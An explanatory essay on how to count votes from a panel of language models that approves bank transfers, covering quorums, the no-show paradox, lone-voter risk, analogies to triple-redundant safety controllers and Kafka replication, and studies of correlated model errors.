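Researchers have used all-or-nothing counting in practice to label data. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tests software that decides whether patients qualify for clinical trials. To produce reference labels for the test, five judges read each patient's chart and the trial's criteria and answered "eligible", "ineligible" or "inconclusive". All five judges were GPT-5, each given a different framing of the task, such as a first screening, a check on whether the patient meets the protocol, or a checklist.

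The label was undefined if any of the five judges gave a non-decisive answer, returned text that the parser couldn't read, or failed with an error. Otherwise, three votes out of five decided it. Agreement among four judges was therefore not enough if the fifth said "inconclusive". The researchers obtained labels for 552 of 590 patient-trial pairs, 278 eligible and 274 ineligible. They dropped the other 38 (6.4%) because a judge's output or some of the material the judges needed was unavailable.

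The rule suits building a test set, because dropping 38 pairs makes the set only slightly smaller. It may also make the set slightly easier, since an "inconclusive" from any judge removes the pair. The bank can't drop a transfer, because someone is waiting for the money. Each voided decision either blocks a payment or needs a person to review it, and voided decisions quickly become more common as models are added. If each of five models independently fails to answer 5% of the time, all five answer on only 77% of requests (0.95⁵), while at least three answer on 99.9%.

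All-or-nothing counting also has the no-show paradox, because it amounts to a quorum of five. With three allows, one refusal and one missing vote, the program voids the decision and blocks the transfer. If the missing model votes "refuse", the panel is complete and "allow" wins by three to two. A bank that wants a vote from every model could require five allows, which is the strictest form of full-panel counting. An extra "refuse" would then never help a payment go through, but a single faulty model could block every payment.

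### Ties and questions with more than two answers

A single missing vote can leave the panel tied at two to two. Full-panel counting needs no special rule for this, because two votes to allow are too few. Under valid-only counting, the designers have to write a tie rule, and it's easy to get wrong. If they mean "more than half" of the valid votes but the program requires only "at least half", it will release money on every tie.

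Some models of elections, including Herrera and Mattozzi's, break ties at random. That does little harm in a theory of large electorates, where exact ties are rare. At the bank, random tie-breaking would approve half of the evenly split transfers, and the same invoice could fail on Monday and pass on Tuesday. Pauly's acceptance quorum leaves the status quo in place after a tie, which for the bank means blocking the transfer. The log should still show a system abstention, since the panel didn't adopt "refuse". A panel with an even number of models also needs a fixed threshold above half, because with four models and a threshold of two, "allow" and "refuse" could both qualify.

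Offering more answers creates a different problem, because it can split the votes against paying. Suppose the bank also lets its models answer "refer to a person" or "ask for documents". Two models vote "allow", and the other three each choose a different one of the remaining answers. A rule that adopts the most common answer pays the invoice, although three of the five models would not have released the money yet. Requiring at least three "allow" votes prevents this. The program can then count the other three answers together as "don't pay now" and use the individual answers to choose the next step.

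If each model gives a single label, a simple count without a quorum can't produce the no-show paradox. If models rank the options instead, the voting rule itself can produce it. The single transferable vote, for example, eliminates the weakest option in each round and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. According to *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (2026), the likelihood of the paradox in simulations could exceed 95% with eight to ten options arranged along a single scale.

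Other ranking rules choose the option that beats every rival head to head, if there is one. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) shows that with four or more options, whether such a rule can avoid the paradox depends on the number of voters. It is safer to let each model mark every option it finds acceptable and add up the marks. *Participation Incentives in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (2023) proves that rules which score such ballots never penalise a group of voters for taking part, while most rules that fill a committee's seats one at a time can do so.

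When answers are numbers, the middle value can serve the same purpose as a majority vote. GE's software uses the middle of three sensor readings, taking 150 from 152, 150 and 110, so a single faulty sensor can't change the result much. The bank could ask each model for a risk score from 0 to 100 and pay if the middle score is below 50. If three of the five models return 10, 20 and 70 and the other two time out, the middle of the valid scores is 20 and the payment goes through. If the program enters 100 for each missing score, the list becomes 10, 20, 70, 100 and 100, the middle score is 70, and the payment stops. Filling the gaps this way is equivalent to full-panel counting, because three of the five models must return a score below 50 before the bank pays.

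## Why is one valid answer not a consensus?

Under full-panel counting, a lone "allow" is one vote out of five and releases nothing. Under valid-only counting, the same vote is 100% of the valid responses, and only the quorum keeps it from deciding the payment. A program without a quorum can look perfectly reasonable:

```
valid  = responses that read "allow" or "refuse"
answer = most common item in valid
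rate   = votes for answer / number of items in valid
if rate >= 2/3:  adopt answer
else:            adopt nothing
```

Suppose four models time out and the fifth answers "allow". Only one valid answer is counted, so the agreement rate is 1/1, or 100%. It would also have been 100% if the model had answered "refuse". Either answer would pass any agreement threshold, because there is no other answer to compare it with.

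If all five models fail, the program divides by zero and raises an error that somebody will probably notice. If only one model responds, there is no error. Five models that each err independently 10% of the time have an average agreement rate of about 90%, so an outage that leaves one model running would increase the figure on the bank's dashboard to 100%.

Three votes always meet a two-thirds threshold when only two answers are permitted, just as a single vote does. They must split three to nothing or two to one, so the more common answer always has at least two thirds. But with three votes, at least two models must support the winning answer, so one mistaken model can't decide the result by itself, as it can when it is the only one voting.

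The corrected procedure checks the quorum before it calculates anything:

```
n = 5;  q = 3;  t = 2/3          # do not start if q < 2
valid = panel members whose response reads "allow" or "refuse"
v     = number of members in valid
if v < q:      return ABSTAIN, "quorum not met", v, n
answer = most common answer in valid
rate   = votes for answer / v
if rate >= t:  return answer, votes for answer, v, n
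return ABSTAIN, "threshold not reached", v, n
```

The program counts panel members instead of responses because, if it replaced each timed-out model with another call to the one still working, it could collect five matching votes from a single model. It also returns v and n with every result, so that anyone reading the log can tell a full panel from a reduced one. The check on q is there because someone who wants to keep payments moving during an outage may be tempted to set the quorum to one, which would bring back the original fault.

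This is the smallest repair, and it leaves the no-show paradox in place. A fixed requirement of three "allow" votes fixes both problems.

### What a lone voter costs

Suppose each model errs independently 10% of the time, and the bank adopts an answer only if all valid votes agree. With five valid votes, the bank adopts a wrong answer only when all five models are wrong, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. With one valid vote, the probability of adopting a wrong answer is 0.1.

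Now suppose that 1 request in 100 leaves a single voter and the other 99 get all five votes. Out of 100,000 requests, the results are:

| Valid votes | Requests | Chance of adopting a wrong answer | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99,000 | 0.00001 | about 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |

Requests left with a single voter add 0.001 to the overall probability of a wrong decision, about a hundred times what the full panel contributes. They are 1% of requests but produce 99% of the errors, and they raise selective error from about 0.0017% to 0.17%. For the two cases to contribute equally, only about 1 request in 10,000 could be left with a single voter.

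If each of the five models independently fails to answer 5% of the time, exactly one valid response remains on about 0.003% of requests. For this to happen on 1% of requests, each model would have to fail more than a fifth of the time. A shared cause, such as a network fault at the bank or an invoice too long for four of the models, can make it that common much more easily. Invoices that long aren't typical, so the surviving model may make more errors on them than its error rate on ordinary payments suggests.

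The hundredfold gap also depends on the five models making independent mistakes. If shared blind spots made all five wrong together once in 1,000 requests, the lone-voter path would only double the total. Redundant hardware raises the same concern. In its *Review of Triconex Corporation Topical Reports 7286-545* (2001), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes that the three paths of the Tricon controller use identical hardware and software, so one cause could defeat all of them.

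The case against counting only the models that return valid answers rests on this arithmetic and on practice in other fields, not on a recorded accident involving an AI panel. The three-judge committee described earlier shows that researchers do build aggregators with this gap. How much harm the gap does depends on how often a panel shrinks to one voter, which the bank can learn only from its own logs.

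### Whether to run on one channel

Engineers who build safety controllers for refineries and turbines have to make the same decision. Their controllers shut down, or "trip", the plant when they detect a dangerous condition. Many have three channels, each a separate path from sensor to output, and trip the plant when two of the three signal a trip. Engineers write this rule as 2oo3, for "two out of three".

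Rockwell Automation's *8000 Series TMR System Safety Manual* (2013) describes a system in which, after one channel fails safely, either of the remaining two can shut down the plant. If a second channel fails, the system goes to its safe state, whatever the third indicates. Engineers call this 3-2-0, after the number of channels in use at each stage. A 3-2-1-0 system continues on the last channel and stops only when that one fails too.

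The main argument for stopping when only one valid answer remains is that a fault can stay hidden. Rockwell Automation describes covert faults that prevent a system from responding when it needs to, with no outward sign beforehand. Comparing two or more channels can expose such a fault, but a single remaining channel has only its own self-tests.

In *TMR Concept*, an online forum thread, Ritika asks why a plant should stop if two of its three processors failed independently and the third is healthy. One engineer replies that the two may have failed because neither could solve for the inputs it received, and that no processor is left to confirm the third. A forum reply is weak evidence of industry practice, but the reasoning applies well to a panel of models. If four of five models fail to return a verdict on the same invoice, the invoice is a likely cause, and the fifth model's "allow" deserves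 less trust than usual.

Engineers who continue on one channel usually do so to avoid unnecessary shutdowns, which can be expensive. Reliabilityweb's *why a single safety controller failure triggered a gas turbine trip* describes a generator that tripped after one of its controllers degraded over ten minutes. The logs showed simultaneous fire, gas and emergency-button signals, but the process data showed no emergency. Another contributor to the forum thread considers 3-2-1-0 acceptable when a plant bought triplicated hardware only to avoid nuisance trips, and treats 3-2-0 as the normal choice for most other uses. A third writes that his company's controllers can run on one processor under restrictive conditions, but that the company adds its own logic to trip the plant when that happens.

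Manufacturers' documents also allow a system to run on one channel. The output blocks in GE's system follow the last controller when the other two are offline. Rockwell's manual describes a two-channel arrangement, 2-1-0, that drops to one channel with diagnostics before it fails safe. So safety engineers can accept acting on one channel, but they ask what shows that it works when the missing channels can't check it.

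Language models have little equivalent to a controller's self-test, which can find a stuck output or corrupted memory. A model can reply on time, in the right format, with a clear "allow", and still have misjudged the invoice, with nothing in the response to reveal the error. The argument for 3-2-0 is therefore stronger for a panel deciding about money than for controllers with good diagnostics.

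### Limits on reduced running

When engineers let a system run with fewer channels, they usually limit how long it can run that way. In *Graceful Degradation in Functional Safety*, Houtermans (2026) gives the example of a machine with three speed sensors. If one sensor fails, the machine continues on two for up to 24 hours. If a second fails, or nobody repairs the first in time, the machine shuts down. The 24-hour limit comes from reliability calculations for this example, and Houtermans points out that IEC 61508, the main international standard for such systems, sets no fixed limit.

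In GE's triplicated system, a controller that detects a fault in its periodic self-test starts an eight-hour timer. When the timer runs out, that controller shuts down its own inputs and outputs for the affected part of the plant. The real outputs don't change, because the other two controllers outvote it. In one of the manual's examples, a second controller then detects the same fault and starts its own eight-hour timer. The real outputs change only when that timer expires, sixteen hours after the first detection and after operators have had two rounds of warnings.

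The German electrical manufacturers' association goes furthest. ZVEI's *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019) covers machines with two safety channels and would allow one to run on its remaining channel for up to a week, under these conditions:

- Diagnostics must show that the fault was a random component failure. A fault with a cause that could affect both channels requires an immediate stop.
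- A second fault ends the reduced running at once.
- The operator can't start another week without a repair.
- The machine must signal its condition to the people operating it.

This is an industry proposal, and ZVEI acknowledges that no standard described this kind of operation at the time. It also warns against extending the period just because the calculations for random failures allow it, since a shared cause could still disable the second channel.

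The first condition helps the bank decide whether to continue after a failure. A confirmed outage at one provider looks like an ordinary component failure, and the other four models can carry on. If several models from different companies fail on one invoice while handling others normally, the bank should suspect a shared cause and stop.

A limit in hours suits a machine because the chance of a second failure grows while it runs. A payment panel's exposure grows with the number and size of the payments it approves, so the bank could limit those as well. For example, it might let a reduced panel release at most 20 payments or £10,000 in total before a person has to review the situation.

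### What two remaining channels can do

Two channels can reveal a disagreement but can't settle it. Designers have to decide in advance what happens when the channels disagree, and Rockwell's manual gives the two options. In a one-out-of-two (1oo2) system, either channel can shut down the plant, so the system rarely misses a real danger but shuts down more often without cause. In a two-out-of-two (2oo2) system, both channels must call for a shutdown, which reduces false alarms but makes a missed danger more likely.

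For the bank, the equivalent of a trip is a blocked transfer. If models err independently 10% of the time, whether the transfer is good or bad, the options compare as follows:

| Models left | Rule | Bad transfer paid | Good transfer blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | two "refuse" votes block | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 2 | either model can block | 1% | 19% |
| 2 | both must refuse to block | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | its answer decides | 10% | 10% |

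Two models can be very good at stopping bad transfers, even better than three voting by majority, but they then block almost a fifth of the good ones. No rule for two models keeps both errors low. With one model, there is no way to trade one error for the other, because each mistake becomes the final decision, whether the model approves a bad transfer or blocks a good one.

A program can easily implement the wrong one of these rules by accident. Houtermans describes the machine's state after one sensor fails as 1oo2, and the alarm in the sample code uses the same label. But the code trips the machine only if at least two valid sensors read above the speed limit. With two sensors left, both must detect the danger, which is 2oo2. If one silently reads low, the machine keeps running. An engineer who trusted the alarm would think that either sensor could stop the machine.

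The code has this effect because a sensor marked as invalid adds nothing to the trip count, so it works like a vote to keep running. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes a hardware version, in which a three-unit system becomes 1oo2 if a unit fails with its circuit open and 2oo2 if it fails with its circuit shorted. As with GE's duplex default, the missing unit in effect keeps voting, and how it failed determines its vote. The bank should therefore test its program with each model removed in turn and check which votes release the money.

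### A software parallel: copies that count as "all"

Kafka is open-source software that stores streams of messages for other programs. It keeps copies of each message on several servers and tracks which servers are up to date, which are called the in-sync set. A program that sends a message can set Kafka to confirm it only after every server in the set has a copy. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the set can shrink.

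The Apache Kafka bug report *provide strong consistency with reasonable availability* shows how a confirmed message could be lost. Servers A, B and C start with identical copies. B and C restart and drop out of the set of servers that must have a message before it is confirmed. A program then sends a message to A, which confirms it because A is the only server left in the set. A's disk fails before B and C have copied the message, so the message is lost. The person who filed the report was willing to let the service stop when two servers were down, as long as no message was lost. No combination of settings in that version could prevent loss in that case and also keep the service running without loss when only one server was down. The developers fixed the problem in version 0.8.2.0.

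According to a later draft proposal on Apache Kafka's wiki, when only one server is in sync, asking for confirmation from "all" has the same effect as asking for confirmation from one. A separate setting addresses this by specifying the minimum number of servers that must be in sync. Users typically keep three copies and set the minimum to two. Conduktor's *min in sync replicas* explains that losing one server then makes no difference, but if two are unavailable, Kafka rejects new messages with an error.

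Even when the minimum is met, every server currently in the set must acknowledge a message, according to the Kafka 4.3 documentation cited in SoftwareMill's *Apache Kafka Replica Followers*. "All" therefore works like an approval threshold of 100% of valid responses, and the minimum works like a quorum. Kafka needs both for the same reason the corrected program above does.

The parallel with Kafka applies to the counting rule, but not to how likely a lone answer is to be wrong. Kafka's servers store copies of one message, and a surviving copy is normally correct, whereas a model's surviving vote may have been wrong from the start. Confluent's *Kafka Replication and Committed Messages* notes that Kafka doesn't handle cases where bugs or foul play make servers return arbitrary or malicious responses. Kafka's minimum protects against losing a good message, while a quorum of models is meant to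 protect against acting on a bad answer.

### When a single answer can be used

One answer can still be better than none. A journalist checking a claim may be glad of a verdict from the only model that replied, provided its source is clearly stated. If the bank would let that model approve that payment alone when all five were working, an outage at the other four is no reason to hold the money. This might be true of a £40 invoice from a supplier that the bank's client has paid every month for years. If the bank would normally want more than one model to agree, its reason for wanting that still applies during an outage.

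The single answer has to meet a standard set for one model, based on that model's own record, not the panel's. In the earlier example, the full panel is wrong once in 100,000 requests and the lone model once in ten. The record should also come from the kind of requests that the other models don't answer. After an outage, the bank can send the affected requests to the models that timed out and compare their answers with the lone model's. This doesn't reverse any payments, but it gives a rough estimate of how often the lone model was right. It is less useful for requests that the other models declined to assess, since they would probably decline again.

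The record of such a decision should make its origin hard to miss:

```
outcome:    ALLOW_SINGLE_SOURCE
source:     model D
valid:      1 of 5
missing:    3 timeouts, 1 refusal to engage
agreement:  not applicable
```

When only one model gives a valid answer, the agreement rate is "not applicable" rather than 100%. People could mistake 100% for a unanimous panel, and averaging it into a report would make outages look like periods of strong agreement.

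People also need to see the label while they can still act on it. ZVEI recommends a yellow light for a machine in a degraded state, since yellow is the standard colour for an abnormal condition. When a machine relies on its operator to take extra precautions, ZVEI requires the operator to acknowledge the change within a set time. Otherwise, the machine moves to a safe state. A payment system could similarly hold a single-source approval until a named member of staff acknowledges it.

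Software needs the label too, because a payment system that receives "allow" with a note attached might read only the "allow". A separate outcome code forces the bank to write a rule for which payments a single model can approve. Any system without such a rule should treat the code as unknown and block the transfer.

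## How many valid responses are enough?

So far, the bank's quorum of three has been an assumption. The classic argument for asking more voters is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, and each member independently has the same probability of being right. If that probability is greater than one half, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows from one odd size to the next, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group gets very large. If the probability is less than one half, the majority becomes less accurate as the group grows.

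If each model errs 10% of the time, a majority vote of three errs 2.8% of the time, a majority vote of five 0.86%, and a majority vote of nine 0.09%. By this arithmetic, the bank could reach any level of safety by adding models.

All of this assumes that the models make mistakes independently. Among transfers that should be blocked, a model must be no more likely to wrongly answer "allow" when another model has done so, and the same must hold for mistakes on good transfers. Hiding the models' votes from each other doesn't guarantee this. Their training data overlaps and they all read the same invoice, so a skilful forgery can mislead all five for the same reason.

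### When one cause misleads every model

A simple model shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose that on 3% of transfers, something about the case leads every model to the same wrong answer. On the other 97%, the models err independently, each with probability e. Each model should still err 10% of the time overall, so 0.03 + 0.97e = 0.10, which makes e about 7.2%. The probability that v valid votes are all wrong is then:

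P(all wrong) = 0.03 + 0.97eᵛ

The last two columns of the table assume that the bank adopts an answer only if every valid vote agrees.

| Valid votes | All wrong, independent errors | All wrong, common cause | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 100% | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.035 | 87% | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 81% | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.030 | 70% | 0.043 |

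Requiring a second vote removes most of the risk that more votes can remove. A third vote reduces the risk slightly further, and after that it stays at 0.030, because more votes don't help in the 3% of cases that mislead every model.

Selective error rises when the number of votes increases from three to five. Each added model can err alone and break up a correct unanimous vote, while errors shared by all the models stay unanimous. Out of 10,000 transfers, three models agree on 8,052 and are wrong on 304 of those, while five models agree on 6,970 and are wrong on 300.

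A majority rule doesn't have this problem, but under the common-cause model its error rate has the same floor of 3%, however large the panel. A majority vote of three models errs 4.4% of the time and a vote of five errs 3.3%, compared with 0.86% for five independent models.

How many votes are worth requiring depends on how rare shared failures are. If a shared failure occurred only once in 1,000 transfers and each model still erred 10% of the time, three votes would all be wrong with probability 0.0020 and four with probability 0.0011, so requiring a fourth vote would nearly halve the risk. The bank can't tell how rare shared failures are from the votes alone, because five models fooled by a forgery produce the same tally as five models looking at a genuine invoice. To estimate the rate, it needs cases where it already knows the right answer.

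### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ran this kind of test on nine models from seven families, where a family is a set of related models from one developer. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama 4 models. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three collections. In two collections, they read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose between two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their majority label as the right answer.

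For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every error and a 0 for every correct answer, then calculated how strongly the errors of each pair of judges were correlated. The average of those correlations, written φ̄, goes into a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for survey samples:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

Here k is the number of judges and n_eff is the number of effective votes. If errors are uncorrelated, φ̄ is 0 and all k votes count in full. If every judge makes exactly the same errors, φ̄ is 1 and the panel is worth one vote. On the first collection φ̄ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. The other two collections gave 2.35 and 2.48, and a test in which judges picked the better of two chatbot answers gave 1.99.

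Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help. With φ̄ at 0.391, n_eff cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, and five judges already provide 1.96. By the same formula, the five models in the common-cause example, with a φ̄ of 0.28, amount to 2.4 effective votes.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the first collection, while Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8% there and beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on the other two collections. The bank would need labelled cases to find out which model is best, so these results don't mean it should use only one. Weighting the judges by accuracy hardly helped. Asking them to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike and lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94.

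All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the first 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Because there were three possible labels, they could all be wrong without agreeing, and they gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 51. Unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if errors were independent. They were still more reliable than majority answers on the items where the judges split, which were wrong 37% of the time.

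These figures may overstate how often the models made the same errors. The sample deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so in some cases the models may all have preferred a defensible minority reading. Kohli partly answers this objection by looking at 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed, where the number of effective votes rose only to 2.67. People's errors are correlated too, and ten human labels per item amounted to an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes.

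The figure of about two votes may not apply to a bank, because these judges were each wrong on roughly a third of the first collection, and models checking routine invoices should do much better. The method still applies, as does the warning that seven models from different brands can provide far fewer than seven independent opinions.

### What a correlation figure leaves out

Effective votes summarise how often pairs of models err together, but a panel's safety depends on how often three or more do. Two panels can match on every pairwise figure and still differ in the errors they let through. Suppose three models each examine 1,000 bad transfers:

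| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transfers each model would allow | 100 | 100 |
| Bad transfers each pair would both allow | 20 | 20 |
| Bad transfers all three would allow | 20 | 0 |
| Paid if all three must answer "allow" | 20 | 0 |
| Paid if two must answer "allow" | 20 | 60 |

Both panels have about 2.5 effective votes. If the bank requires three votes, Panel B is perfectly safe, but if it requires only two, Panel B is much worse than Panel A. The bank couldn't work this out from the correlations.

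A system that always returns one of its models' answers, whether it chooses by vote or in some other way, has no right answer to choose when every model is wrong. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions on which this happens. Chen (2026) proves this general version in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and proposes measuring β.

Chen then measured β across 67 models from 21 providers. The June 2026 version reported that all 67 failed on 17 of 330 questions (5.2%) from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. This was about two and a half times the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations, and it looked like strong evidence that the models shared blind spots.

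According to the study's project page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), an audit published in September traced all 17 failures to the evaluation. Sixteen were grading defects, such as a reference answer of "864 inches²" that no response could match, and one was a truncated answer. The corrected β on MATH-500 is 0 out of 330. Across all the audited benchmarks, there was only one question that every model got wrong. It was one of 124 MMLU-Pro questions, and reviewers judged it ambiguous.

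The ceiling still holds because it is simple arithmetic, but most of the evidence that leading models often all fail together is gone. The correction is also a reason to treat Kohli's 51 items with care, since a doubtful reference label makes every judge look wrong at once. Still, some of that pattern seems to reflect a real shared bias among the judges. About half of the wrong answers on those items were "contradiction", which was the right label for only 16.5% of the collection.

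A β of zero for 67 models does not guarantee a β of zero for a panel of five, because a smaller panel is less likely to include a model that gets the question right. Even when two of the five are right, the majority can still be wrong. The ceiling applies only to a perfect selector, which would always pick a model that is right. *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* concludes that the hard part is knowing which model to trust on each question. Chen's attempts to train software to do this gained almost nothing over always using the best model.

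### Unanimous wrong answers

People check medical claims by asking several chatbots, and researchers at HSE University in St Petersburg tested this habit in a study in *Scientific Reports*. According to Naked Science's *Ученые из России обнаружили систематические ошибки ИИ при проверке медицинской информации*, ten models classified 108 health claims, which medical specialists had helped to label, as true, false or disputed, in Russian and in English. Four instructions, varied settings and three repeats brought the total to about 90,000 ratings.

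The three strongest models agreed on 90 of the 108 claims, and 31% of those shared verdicts were wrong. A vote among three models was wrong on 32.4% of all claims, so a rule that answered only when all three agreed would have barely improved accuracy.

Dmitry Beskromny, who founded a communications agency, told the Russian magazine Эксперт that in 26 of the 28 wrong unanimous verdicts, the models called a claim disputed when specialists had classed it as true or false. For example, the specialists rated the claim that rosehip tea raises blood sugar as false, but the models called it disputed on the grounds that someone might drink the tea with sugar or honey. The models used "disputed" in almost 60% of their ratings, though only 26% of the claims belonged in that category. When they rated a claim true or false, they were right 87% to 96% of the time, Naked Science reports.

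A panel like the bank's can make two kinds of shared error, and one does more harm than the other. If all five models accept a forged invoice, the bank loses the money, whereas if they all hedge on a sound one, the transfer stops and somebody has to review it. The bank should measure the two kinds separately, because a single figure for shared error hides this difference.

Asking one system the same question repeatedly is an even weaker test than asking several systems. *Unanimously Wrong* reports that eight answers from one system all agreed on 55% to 59% of questions in three medical question sets. In those sets, 13.4%, 17.7% and 22.3% of the unanimous answers were incorrect.

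The same study tried to expose wrong answers that the models agreed on by asking again with retrieved evidence against the agreed answer. The majority then changed on 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and on only 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. Telling the models to play devil's advocate, without new evidence, changed none of 746 agreed answers. The effect of the evidence varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B changed 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers, but also as many as 28.3% of its correct ones. The results suggest that new evidence tests a panel's agreement better than an instruction to be sceptical.

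High agreement can also lead evaluators to overrate a panel. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled the types of mistakes school pupils made in mathematics tutoring sessions. The study used kappa to measure agreement, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. The models' kappa with each other was 0.17 to 0.19 higher than that of two human raters before the raters settled their differences. Yet the models' majority label reached a kappa of only 0.568 with the final human labels, against 0.597 for the best single model. That gap is well within the margin of error, so the vote wasn't clearly worse than the best single model, but nothing suggests it was better.

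### Adding a different kind of evidence

If models share blind spots, an obvious remedy is to replace one of them with something that isn't a language model. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, tried this on code. Seven models read 3,241 candidate programs and voted on whether each was correct, without running them. Shu then replaced one model's vote with the result of running about a fifth of each program's tests.

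The number of effective votes didn't measurably change, but replacing a randomly chosen judge raised accuracy by 1.82 percentage points from a baseline of 82.44%. The whole gain came from the 16.2% of programs on which the judges had split four to three, where accuracy rose by 11.2 points. Accuracy on the other programs couldn't change, because changing one vote out of seven can't reverse a majority of five to two or larger. On one-vote margins, accuracy also rose by 10.4 points in a setup with nine judges and by 23.3 points in one with harder problems.

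These results support adding an extra check when a vote is close, as at least one earlier system did. But checking only close votes is not enough, because 370 of the panel's 569 errors came with a wider margin, where replacing one vote could not change the outcome. The test result alone was right 87.60% of the time, more often than the panel or any combination of the two that Shu reports for these programs, so counting it as one vote in seven wasted most of its value.

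Shu's check could never reject a correct program, because a program counted as correct only if it passed the full set of tests, and the check ran part of that set. Few real checks have this advantage. A bank's checks, for example, will sometimes reject good payments.

The bank can have a program compare the account number on the invoice with the one in the supplier's verified record. If this check counts as one of five votes, four fooled models can outvote a mismatch. Making it a separate requirement for every payment means a mismatch blocks the transfer whatever the models answer. The check also addresses the common cause of the models' errors, because the record doesn't come from the forged invoice.

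Shu's finding about margins needs a small adjustment for a rule that requires three "allow" votes out of five. The result then depends on the number of "allow" votes. One changed vote can alter the result when there are two or three "allow" votes, even if some of the other votes are missing.

### Setting the quorum

For the bank, three "allow" votes are a sensible starting point. In the common-cause example, a third vote brings the risk of a unanimous error close to its minimum, and requiring more would mainly block good payments. A panel of five is still useful because it can lose two members and have three left. The extra members mostly protect against missing votes, and the bank shouldn't expect them to add much accuracy.

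The three votes should come from three different model families. Two versions of one developer's model may share training data and go down in the same outage, and an attack that works on one may well work on the other. A fine-tuned copy of an open model belongs to the same family as the original, even if another company sells it under a different name.

It matters where the program applies this requirement. Suppose two of the bank's five models belong to the same family, and the rule asks for three allows plus valid responses from three families. Both related models and one other answer "allow", while the remaining two time out. Only two families have responded, so the transfer is blocked. If one of the slow models had answered "refuse", it would have supplied the third family and the payment would have gone through. This is the no-show paradox again, and the bank can avoid it by counting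 families only among the "allow" votes:

```
allow    = panel members whose response reads "allow"
families = number of different model families in allow
if families >= 3:  release the transfer
else:              block it
```

There is only weak evidence for the idea behind the rule, that different model families make different errors. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was only 0.047 higher for pairs from the same family than for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were each from different families, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.603. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective votes to 1.93, because the strongest judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Chen also found a small gap, with correlations of 0.528 within families and 0.459 across them on a mix of tests, and 0.402 against 0.380 on MMLU-Pro.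 Those figures are rough because they predate the grading audit. A family requirement takes little effort and prevents the most obvious duplication, but the bank can't treat it as proof of independence.

For that, it has to measure joint errors on its own payments. It could collect past transfers with known outcomes, run all five models on them, and count how often at least three families would have allowed a bad one. The sample needs to include enough known bad transfers, since several hundred ordinary payments might not contain any fraud. If no three families allow the same transfer among 300 known bad ones, the true rate is probably below 1%. Nine such failures would put the estimate at 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4% to 5.6%. It also needs a separate count of how often the rule would block good transfers.

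Somebody should also read every case that all five models got wrong, as in the MATH-500 audit. Some will be mislabelled transfers. The real failures may share a feature, such as a recent change of bank details, that the bank can check for separately from the vote.

The same data show how much the number of effective votes in a quorum depends on which models answer. Five models can form ten different groups of three. If three judges were all correlated at the highest level Kohli measured between any two, they would have 1.4 effective votes. At the lowest level, 0.161, they would have 2.3. The bank should look at its worst group of three, because on some days those will be the only models working.

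All these measurements apply to one particular panel, so replacing a model means repeating them. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much one member can matter. Three judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic decided whether answers about office documents stated particular facts. When the researchers left out any one judge, the other two reached the full panel's verdict on only 78% to 89% of items. Two matching votes are a majority of three, so on the rest the other two must have disagreed and the missing judge had cast the deciding vote. The Google model was stricter than the others, and replacing it with a lenient one would have raised the scores without any answer improving.

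A more accurate replacement can make a panel worse if its errors overlap more with those of the existing members. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kohli's panel raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, although Gemini was more accurate than several of the judges that stayed. The bank should therefore compare the old and new panels on the stored transfers, not just the old and new models. It should do this before the new model votes on real payments, and again whenever the log shows that a provider has changed the version behind a model's name. If joint errors are too common, requiring a fourth family will help only with transfers where that family's models would have answered "refuse".

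## What does abstaining on disagreement gain, and what does it cost?

With five valid votes, the bank can adopt any answer that gets at least three, or it can require four or five and abstain when no answer gets that many. A higher threshold lowers coverage, but the bank hopes it will also lower selective error. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the answers it gives up would have been right.

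### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow analyzed this tradeoff in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits him with the cost-based version of the problem. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, an abstention has a loss of c, and a right answer has no loss. If the system's best answer is right with probability p, its expected loss is 1 − p, so the system should abstain when 1 − p is at least c. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule for any kind of loss. The system should reject an input when the expected loss from answering reaches the loss from rejecting.

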